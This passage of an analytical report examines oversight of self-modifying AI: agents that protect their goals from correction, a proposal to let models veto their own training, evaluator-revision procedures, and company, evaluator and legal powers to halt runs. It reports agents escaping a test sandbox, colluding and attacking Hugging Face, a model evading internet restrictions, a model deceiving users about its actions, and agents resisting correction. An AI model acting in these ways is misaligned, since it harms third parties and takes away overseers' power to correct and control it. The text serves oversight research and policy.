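|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | Makes no difference | 10 | 5 |
| Ignorant | The current one | No | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | The current one | Yes | 0 | 5 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it assumes it will keep playing as before, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent refuses. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are equally good by its original utility function.

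The proof relies on strong assumptions:

- The agent's beliefs about the world and its utility function do not depend on which modifications it has made.
- Its initial policy is already optimal.
- It knows how each action would modify it.

The guarantee covers only situations the agent reaches. It also does not stop the agent from tampering with the chess program to make it report false wins, because that changes the agent's input and not its utility function.

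The main drawback is that the agent protects mistaken goals as firmly as good ones. If the designers wrote the wrong utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the agent to improve its utility function through learning, it will want to modify itself to stop learning. The robot in the off-switch game accepts correction because it is unsure of its goal, but a realistic agent treats its current utility function as final.

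A new evaluator can be approved in three ways, which correspond to hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents. A hedonistic procedure uses the new evaluator's scores, so it always approves a lenient evaluator. An ignorant procedure tests the evaluator on past cases and overlooks how a proposer will respond to it. A realistic procedure predicts which changes the new evaluator would let through and judges them by the criterion in force before the revision. This is the safest of the three, but if that criterion is wrong, someone outside the procedure has to be able to correct it.

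### Letting a model refuse its own training

*Consent-Based RL*, a forum post, proposes letting the model itself refuse updates. In its example, a delivery driver cuts across the kerb, runs over pedestrians and arrives sooner, and reinforcement learning then makes this behaviour more likely. Under the proposal, the model would review each record of its actions and train only on the records it approves.

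If the current model approved updates to itself, each update would also change the judge. The judge in the post is therefore a frozen copy of the model from before the training. Copies saved later can also judge, and if the copies disagree, a person reviews the record and investigates what changed between them.

The frozen copy may not understand everything the trained model has learned. In the post's example, a driver hits a box, and only the later model can tell that a person is inside. Comparing copies reveals the problem if one copy knows what is in the box but has not yet learned to accept hitting it. The post predicts that a well-aligned model would still describe the behaviour as bad after training had reinforced it. The post reports no experiments, so this prediction is a hope about how models learn.

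A commenter objected that the scheme amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning with a language model as an additional judge, so it rewards the trained model for making its output look good to that judge. If training produced a million records, 1% of them harmful, and the judge missed 2% of the harmful ones, it would approve 200 harmful records. Training would then make whatever misled the judge more common.

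The proposal also has the same drawback as the realistic agent. Although a model with good values could refuse harmful training, one with bad values could refuse the training meant to correct it. A frozen model could reasonably serve as one of several checks on training data. If it refuses an update, the update should go to a person who can overrule the model, because nobody could correct the model's mistakes if its veto were final.

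### A procedure for revising an evaluator

An operator can put these ideas into practice in four steps.

**Reviewers should set the criterion for approving a revised evaluator before they see the revision.** The criterion must not depend on the new evaluator's scores or on how many changes it accepts. *Veritas* (2026) describes a harness that writes verifiers for agents' tasks and can itself be revised. A model or the researchers propose one edit per round. The edit is kept only if the resulting verifiers agree better with official labels on a set of validation tasks, and an automatic check rejects any edit that names a particular task or benchmark. Only four of 32 rounds produced an edit that was kept.

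Reviewers should run the old and new evaluators on the same set of saved proposals, some harmful and some good, that nobody alters during the comparison. The correct verdict for each proposal should be stored where neither the proposer nor the evaluator can read or edit it. Zhou and colleagues explain that a verifier would confirm the errors of the model it judges if that model could influence it. In their robot design, changes to the verifier must pass a separate set of tests before adoption.

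In this invented example, the operator compares the evaluators on 100 harmful and 100 good candidates.

| | Old evaluator | New evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes accepted | 5 | 9 |
| Good changes refused | 25 | 6 |
| Agreement with the reference | 85% | 92.5% |

The new evaluator agrees with the reference more often, but it accepts almost twice as many harmful changes. Among 1,000 proposals of which 20 are harmful, it would admit about 186 more good changes and 0.8 more harmful ones. That is a good trade if the gate protects prompt wording, but probably not if it protects access to customer data. The criterion for approving a new evaluator should therefore limit false acceptances separately from overall agreement.

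A reviewer should inspect every verdict that differs between the old evaluator and the new one. Suppose the new evaluator accepts five harmful changes that the old one refused, and refuses one that the old one accepted. It also accepts 20 good changes that the old one refused, and refuses one that the old one accepted. The reviewer then has to read 27 cases instead of 200. The difference between five and one could be chance, but the five cases may share a fault that can't be seen in the totals.

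Someone also has to decide which side of a disagreement is wrong. *OpenComputer* (2026) tested automatic checkers for computer tasks on 450 simple examples. The checkers disagreed with a reference evaluation on 159 of these, and the checker was at fault in 76. If an operator had rewritten the checker after every disagreement, more than half of the rewrites would have been to a checker that was not at fault. The repair procedure fixed 68 of the 76, and agreement between the checkers and people rose from 85.2% to 94.1%.

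**Changes to the evaluator should require approval from an authority that they cannot alter.** In Ouroboros, the existing gate approves changes to the review logic. This is better than letting the new logic approve itself, but each accepted revision helps to judge the next, so the standard can loosen gradually. The operator can keep the first evaluator and also compare each new one with it, just as they can when checking the whole system for drift. If the reference verdicts need correcting, a person should approve the correction as a separate change.

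The evaluator and the system should not change in the same step. If both do, nobody can tell whether a higher score reflects a better system or an easier test.

### An evaluator that changes only at checkpoints

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system, built by a Cambridge team, that implements much of this procedure. The system keeps an archive of agents that edit their own code, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The archive also contains evaluators, such as code reviewers, which the system can edit in the same way. The agents cannot edit the program that runs the search and records the scores.

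Between checkpoints, each evaluator stays frozen and grades every agent. At a checkpoint, the system compares the current evaluator with its challengers on an "anchor", a fixed set of examples with known answers. For code reviewers, the examples are patches that were accepted or rejected in earlier projects.

The comparison uses a cautious estimate of accuracy. If an evaluator got S examples right and F wrong, its score is a low percentile of the distribution Beta(1 + S, 1 + F), which describes what its true accuracy could plausibly be. At the 5th percentile, a current evaluator that got 80 of 100 examples right scores about 0.73. A challenger that got nine of ten right scores 0.64, so the current evaluator stays, as it also does in a tie.

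Let Q(e) be evaluator e's true accuracy on the anchor, and suppose every estimate is within η of the truth. Then

> Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η.

The new evaluator's score may be too high by up to η, and the old one's too low by up to η. If η is 2 percentage points, one replacement can lower the true score by at most 4 points, but ten in a row could lower it by 40 if each new evaluator were compared only with its predecessor. Keeping all earlier evaluators as candidates prevents this, because the one selected must then be within 4 points of the best so far.

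After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator. In a control run that kept the old scores, a new evaluator barely changed the ranking of the agents. The system has to test some agents again after deleting their scores, so checkpoints become less frequent as the search continues. If each checkpoint comes after twice as many evaluations as the last, a search with 1,000 evaluations needs at most 2,000 repeats. Replacing the evaluator after every evaluation could require about 500,000 repeats.

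With GPT-6 Astra at a low reasoning setting, the best coding agent passed 82.1% of separate tasks, compared with 75.0% when the evaluator never changed. In writing mathematical proofs, the best agent averaged 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a hand-built system, but fewer of its proofs earned full marks.

These experiments measured ability, so they are weak evidence about safety. The anchor can stop an evaluator from getting much worse at what the anchor tests, but not at anything else. A code reviewer could keep its score on old patches while missing a new way to hide a security hole.

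Iacob and colleagues acknowledge this limit and have tried adding a second objective. Their system's reviewers accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as readily as human-written ones. The researchers therefore had the system reward new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted, while still testing them on the anchor. The resulting reviewer was about equally strict with both kinds of paper. This correction depended on researchers noticing the bias and choosing the new objective.

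### A verifier saved as a fact

*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied language-model agents that write control programs for robots and save useful code and notes for later tasks. In most of the simulated experiments, a separate judge tested the finished programs on starting positions the agent had never seen, and ignored the programs' own claims of success. In self-exploration mode, the agent practised without this judge and had to build its own test of success, which no one checked before the agent relied on it.

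In one such run, an agent using Claude Opus 5 built a verifier to check whether the robot had placed an object correctly. It calibrated the verifier on 16 attempts. Nothing had moved in the three failed attempts, so the agent had no example of an object that moved but ended up in the wrong place.

The verifier passed 699 later attempts and was wrong about 91% of them. Its verdict also determined when the robot stopped, so 637 attempts ended without another try at grasping the object. The agent recorded the verdict as a fact in its notes, so all its later sessions relied on it. That run's overall success rate was 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two runs with the same set-up but without this verifier.

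The verifier probably caused much of this gap, but not necessarily all. Wang and colleagues found that identical set-ups often produced very different scores. For example, two runs of another model differed by 20.9 points.

The calibration was too small to justify relying on the verifier. Even if the verifier had rejected all three failures, its false acceptance rate for failures of that kind could still have been as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. A frozen set with a few dozen misplaced objects would very likely have exposed the fault. The agent's first verifier needed this check as much as any later revision, because it took effect as soon as the agent began using it.

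The operator should also choose some of the test cases. When Wang and colleagues' agents practised on physical robots, they reset the scene themselves and rarely created difficult starting positions. In a task where the robot pushed a T-shaped block into place, only 10 of one agent's 64 practice attempts required turning the block by more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the 10 scenes a human operator set up. Six practice runs across the tasks ended with ten successes in a row, but only one of the resulting programs then succeeded in all ten of the operator's scenes.

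## Giving people the power to stop a change

People have to correct the reference verdicts, read the changes that a gate holds, and decide whether a stopped system may run again. At a large AI developer, several groups do this work, and their powers differ widely.

A new version of a model takes effect in stages. First a training run builds on it, then the developer's staff use it, and later customers get it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes similar stages, with sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse at release. The first two stages matter most for self-modification, because a model can write code and training data for its successor long before customers see it. But most formal powers to stop a model apply to the third stage.

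### What each overseer can see and stop

The table shows the position in late November 2026, mainly at OpenAI, which has published the most detail. The speeds are rough estimates.

| Overseer | What they can see | What they can stop | Who can overrule them | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff reviewers | Code, runs and records in their own area | Changes that need their approval | Their managers | Minutes to days |
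| Senior leaders who review safety cases | The safety case and a written dissent | A frontier training run | Presumably the chief executive or the board | Hours to days |
| Board safety committee | Safety cases and outside assessors' full findings | The release of a model | Presumably the full board | Days to weeks |
| Embedded outside evaluators | What the developer agrees to show them | Nothing | The developer, on access and redactions | Weeks to months |
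| Auditors | The controls the developer opens to them | Nothing directly | The developer, which can ignore the findings | Months |
| Regulators and courts | What the law lets them demand | Sales in their territory, and possibly development | Higher courts and legislators | Months, or less for emergency orders |

The overseers with the most independence are mostly the slowest, and the ones who could act within hours work for the company.

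### Vetoes inside the company

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that the risks of an activity are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power use them. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, since nobody yet knows how to make them as rigorous for AI. A Chinese account of the text by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives the procedure:

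1. The training team writes the case, covering how it trains the model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors it.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent that looks for holes in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. The case goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
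4. During the run, if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.
5. If a new problem undermines the case, such as a newly discovered security hole, the company pauses every affected run.

This is a real veto over training, and in step 4 the run stops if nobody responds, which is the right default. However, somebody only has to acknowledge the alert to keep the timer from stopping the run, and a tired engineer can do that without investigating. The guidelines are also OpenAI's own, so the company can rewrite them, and it was still putting them into practice when it published them.

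Three people with vetoes can stop more dangerous runs than one, though they can also stop more sound ones. Suppose each of three leaders would refuse 60% of dangerous runs and 5% of sound ones, and they decide independently. At least one of them would then refuse 94% of dangerous runs and 14% of sound ones. But three executives who read the same document and report to the same chief executive won't be independent. If they always agree, their three vetoes stop no more than one would. In the newsletter post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi argues for giving vetoes to the board and technical staff as well, so that the power does not sit at one level of management.

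Technical staff are often the first to see a problem, but they depend on the company for their jobs. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The dismissals became public on 1 October. OpenAI accused the three of sharing sensitive information, including with an outside review group, without following proper procedures. They told the board that they had acted within their duties and that the dismissals were terrible for those who remained. A research manager at OpenAI denied that the company fires people for raising concerns. Outsiders can't settle who is right, but either way, a colleague who is unsure of the rules now has a reason to say less to an outside reviewer.

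That September, OpenAI cancelled the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns during testing. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and more inclined to push ahead without the user's permission. OpenAI still hoped to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning, according to thezvi. Cancelling the launch kept the model from customers but left its base model available for training the next one. If the faults lie partly in the base model, later models built on it may inherit them.

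The Safety and Security Committee ranks above management and belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Its formal powers come from OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group, counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained in return for letting the restructuring proceed. The group thinks the most important is that directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not its profits, when they decide on safety and security. Under the Delaware terms, the committee can require measures up to halting a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

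A duty of this kind governs how directors decide the questions that reach them, but it doesn't determine which ones do. The power to halt is also limited, because it refers to releases and not explicitly to training runs. A committee with authority over safety processes could presumably demand changes to a training run, but an explicit power to stop one would be harder to dispute during an emergency.

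Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. The company now makes no commitment to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. A company can have good reasons for this, since a pause by one developer may just give the lead to a less careful one. Still, the change shows how much a voluntary veto depends on the market, because the pledge lapses in a close race, when the pressure to skip safeguards is probably greatest.

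### A week between the attack and the response

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI says that on 20 July it found that its own agents were the likely attackers, and then moved to contain them.

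METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Investigators could reconstruct this activity afterwards, but it did not lead anyone to stop the agents during the attack. The victim reported the break-in before the developer knew that it was responsible.

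The training pause came later still. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused some reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. These pauses gave the company time to improve its safeguards but could not reduce the harm to Hugging Face.

Less time passed between detection and stopping in September, when a model in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a second model that monitors the first caught it. OpenAI stopped the affected run and, by 25 September, had paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. The incident was much smaller than the one in July, so it is weak evidence that the company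 would now stop a large attack in time.

In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene (OpenAI, *Control Room*). Raj (2026) explains the mechanism in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Each research job gets an identification number. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the number is still authorised. A monitor or a person can stop the job by having its number marked as terminated, which makes its next requests fail. If Control Room itself breaks down, all requests fail. Jobs in which a model acts as an agent also need an approved safety case.

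The design puts the veto outside the code of the jobs it controls. Researchers constantly rewrite that code, so a stop button inside it could easily break or disappear. The model has to pass through the central check whatever the job's code does. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the rest of a terminated job can keep running but gets no more output from the model. A reinforcement learning run learns from the model's own attempts, so it should soon have nothing new to learn from.

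The 35 seconds begin when somebody decides to stop the job. OpenAI is working to cut them to zero, but that would have made little difference in July, when a week passed between the end of the attack and OpenAI connecting it to its own agents. It is more useful that a monitor can trigger the stop without waiting for a person. How well this works depends on how often the monitor gives false alarms, because staff who lose a week's experiment to one will want to raise its threshold. As CIOL points out, OpenAI has published no independent test of the system, and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or how many of those stops were mistakes.

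### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Outside evaluators used to test a finished model through an external connection shortly before release. Embedded evaluators work inside the company and can follow a model through training and internal use. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give them access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

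Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that, under the terms Anthropic has disclosed, evaluators can observe training, speak to staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models. Anthropic pays Accenture directly and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

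The choice is hard to reconcile with independence. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. Accenture may still do careful work, but a critical finding could endanger a partnership worth far more than the evaluation. Readers of a favourable report will be unable to tell whether the partnership influenced it.

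OpenAI signed agreements with four research organisations instead. OpenAI, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced them on 16 November.

| Assessor | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI approves most staff contacts |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, a narrower task than METR had proposed |
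| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's task is the most closely related to self-modification. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the organisation's goal as finding out whether models try to subvert the alignment or control of themselves or their successors. Six people will spend four months on four questions: whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the model's written reasoning would reveal it. METR can set its own priorities within the run it studies, and can sample intermediate versions of the model and records from OpenAI's monitors.

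Transluce has published the most detailed terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

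Critics make the same point about the whole programme. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said of OpenAI's messaging system, "Nobody has access to internal Slack." If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, so an employee worried about the company is unlikely to raise it that way. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded assessments yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

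The publication terms have improved. In 2025, outside testers needed OpenAI's written approval to publish their work, according to contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The rule still applied in June 2026, when METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the November agreements, Transluce has editorial control, and OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material. Apollo Research has a similar arrangement, and OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can say if OpenAI declines to confirm it.

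The announcements mention no power to halt a training run. The closest thing is Transluce's access to the Safety and Security Committee, which has some power. Transluce will give the committee its complete, unredacted findings and can bring it disputes over access or redactions. This is useful but slow. Transluce starts in early December and works for six weeks, so the committee can expect the full findings in mid-January at the earliest. By then, a system that changed itself daily would have made about 40 further changes.

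GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear mechanisms for escalating concerns. For a fast training loop, the escalation mechanisms matter more than the reports. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions. An operator can test this in advance by asking who would receive an urgent finding at two in the morning and what that person could switch off.

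### Auditors, regulators and courts

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its November agreements count towards this commitment. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The auditor can report that a control is missing but cannot make the company add one.

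California has gone further in organising the profession. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* covers two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2026. One sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which employ evaluators, and the other creates a register of evaluators. Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether the state should require embedded evaluators at the most powerful developers. These measures could make evaluators more competent and easier to compare, but neither law gives them the authority to stop a system.

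The European Commission has stronger powers. Under the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model, require its provider to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model's availability on the European market or have it withdrawn or recalled. Losing access to that market would seriously hurt any large developer, and the threat may influence decisions long before a release. But withdrawing a model from the market does not in itself stop a company from training with it or using it to build the next one.

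Developers' own compliance documents also emphasize external deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for California and EU law, applies to models the company has deployed externally. It covers internal deployment only in some cases, for risks that arise from circumventing oversight. A self-modifying system used only inside the company could therefore do much of its work outside the framework's coverage.

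Courts may have the broadest power, though nobody yet knows its limits. Florida's attorney general has asked a court for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party approves its safeguards. Some lawyers and commentators doubt that such an order would survive a free speech challenge. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A judge can issue orders that no embedded evaluator can, but would have to learn the technology from the opposing sides while the system kept changing.

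### When approval becomes a formality

A person with full authority to refuse changes still needs time to understand them. The team that investigated the Hugging Face incident, a single event that was already over, had two days on site at OpenAI at first, and six in total after two further invitations. There was so much material that they "had to heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly worse than human researchers in judgement and reliability. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that one member of the team, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

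A simple queue shows how the same problem affects a gate. Suppose three reviewers each spend six hours a day checking changes, and a proper check takes 20 minutes. Together they can check 54 changes a day. If λ changes arrive each day and both arrivals and checking times vary at random, the average time from submission to verdict is roughly

> 1 / (54 − λ) working days.

With 48 changes a day, the average delay is an hour, or one sixth of a working day. With 53, it is a full working day, because a nearly full queue has little slack to recover from a busy morning. At 54 or more, the backlog keeps growing and the average delay never settles.

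Reviewers with a growing backlog tend to check faster. Suppose a reviewer finds half of the harmful changes in the first five minutes of checking, and half of those that remain in each further five minutes. A 20-minute check then finds 94% of the harmful changes.

| Changes a day | Backlog added daily at 20 minutes each | Minutes for each if reviewers keep up | Harmful changes found if they keep up |
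|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | 20 | 94% |
| 60 | 6 | 18 | 92% |
| 216 | 162 | 5 | 50% |
| 540 | 486 | 2 | 24% |

If 2% of changes are harmful, the reviewers miss about one every 17 days at the lowest rate and about eight a day at the highest. Between those rates, the number of changes rises 11-fold, while the number of harmful changes that pass rises about 136-fold. The reviewers still have their veto and may use it every day, so the review process looks much the same from outside. The bottom row is not an extreme case, since the amount of code per engineer at Anthropic is more than 45 times its 2024 average.

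Hiring more reviewers is a weak remedy, because ten times as many changes would require ten times as many reviewers, and the proposer can speed up again the following month. Letting an AI reviewer read everything first is more practical, provided that people also check a random sample of what it passes. Otherwise, people will miss whatever the AI reviewer misses. In the example, if the AI reviewer settles 90% of the 540 changes, people can spend 20 minutes on each of the other 54, but they would have no spare time. To keep the average wait at an hour, the AI reviewer would have to settle 492.

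Unread changes should wait, like any other change without a verdict. If they take effect after a deadline, the gate becomes a passive monitor for every change the reviewers didn't reach. An operator can check whether reviewers are reading carefully by comparing the time they spend on each change with the time a careful reading takes, and by planting a few harmful changes in the queue on the busiest days. If the refusal rate falls whenever the queue grows, the approvals on those days are weak evidence that the changes are safe.

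### The case for an outside veto, and against it

The usual argument for giving an outsider a binding veto is that a developer gains from continuing and bears only part of the harm if it was wrong to continue. The effect on decisions can be large. Let C be the cost of pausing a run, H the harm if a dangerous run goes on, and p the chance that the run is dangerous. If a pause would prevent the harm, it is worthwhile when

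> p > C / H.

Suppose H is 50 times C. Society should want a pause if the chance of danger exceeds 2%, but a company that would bear only a tenth of the harm has reason to pause only above 20%. If the evaluator puts the chance at 10%, the company can rationally continue the run even after an adviser explains why it should stop.

*GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (Transformer, 2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) could not properly test the final safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that other external testers had confirmed this. OpenAI may well have been right, but with a veto, AISI could have required a working test before the launch.

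Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill may also hold back. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind both of the state's new laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful because they want companies "to let us back in". A legal veto would remove part of this pressure, since the company could not avoid the evaluator by declining to renew a contract. It would also be quicker than a lawsuit, because an evaluator already in the building with the authority to order a pause could do so the same day.

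The objections are serious too. An outsider who sees only part of a system may stop the wrong run, and few people have the necessary skills. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues list privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety among the areas an evaluation may need to cover. The incentives can also be distorted in the other direction. Suppose, in the same example, that an outsider would bear only a tenth of the loss from a pause but take the blame for all of the harm. That person would want to stop any run with more than a 0.2% chance of danger, including many worth continuing.

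Liability also makes it harder to give evaluators the power to stop a change. A small nonprofit will hesitate to order a pause if the developer can sue over a mistaken one, but if nobody can sue, the developer has no protection against a careless decision. If an approved run causes harm, the developer may argue that the evaluator shares responsibility. Legislators would have to settle these questions before giving anyone that power.

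Giving evaluators a veto also increases the incentive to influence them. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares AI auditors to the agencies that rated bonds before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. She suggests that companies and governments pay into a common fund for evaluators, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed. The fund would help only if developers could not choose their own evaluator.

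O'Shaughnessy argues that organisations tend to do the minimum when the law requires an assessment, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Developers may also share worrying results much less freely with someone who could use them to shut down a run than with an adviser. A veto could therefore lead the evaluator to detect fewer problems, unless the law also gave the evaluator direct access to the records.

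Delay is probably the weakest objection to a veto over large training runs. These runs are rare enough that a small team would not face the queue that overwhelms reviewers of individual code changes, and OpenAI's own pauses in 2026 lasted only days or weeks. A narrow veto would address most of the other objections. The evaluator could order a pause of up to 72 hours if the safety case for a frontier run is missing, if the developer withholds agreed records, or if a monitor reports a serious breach that nobody has explained. A public authority would then extend the pause or let it lapse. An outsider can verify most of these conditions without understanding the whole model, and a mistaken pause would delay the run by at most three days.

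An outsider's veto would not suit the dozens of small changes a system may make to its own prompts and skills in a day. Those changes need automatic gates, and the outsider would check that the gates work and that nobody has switched them off.
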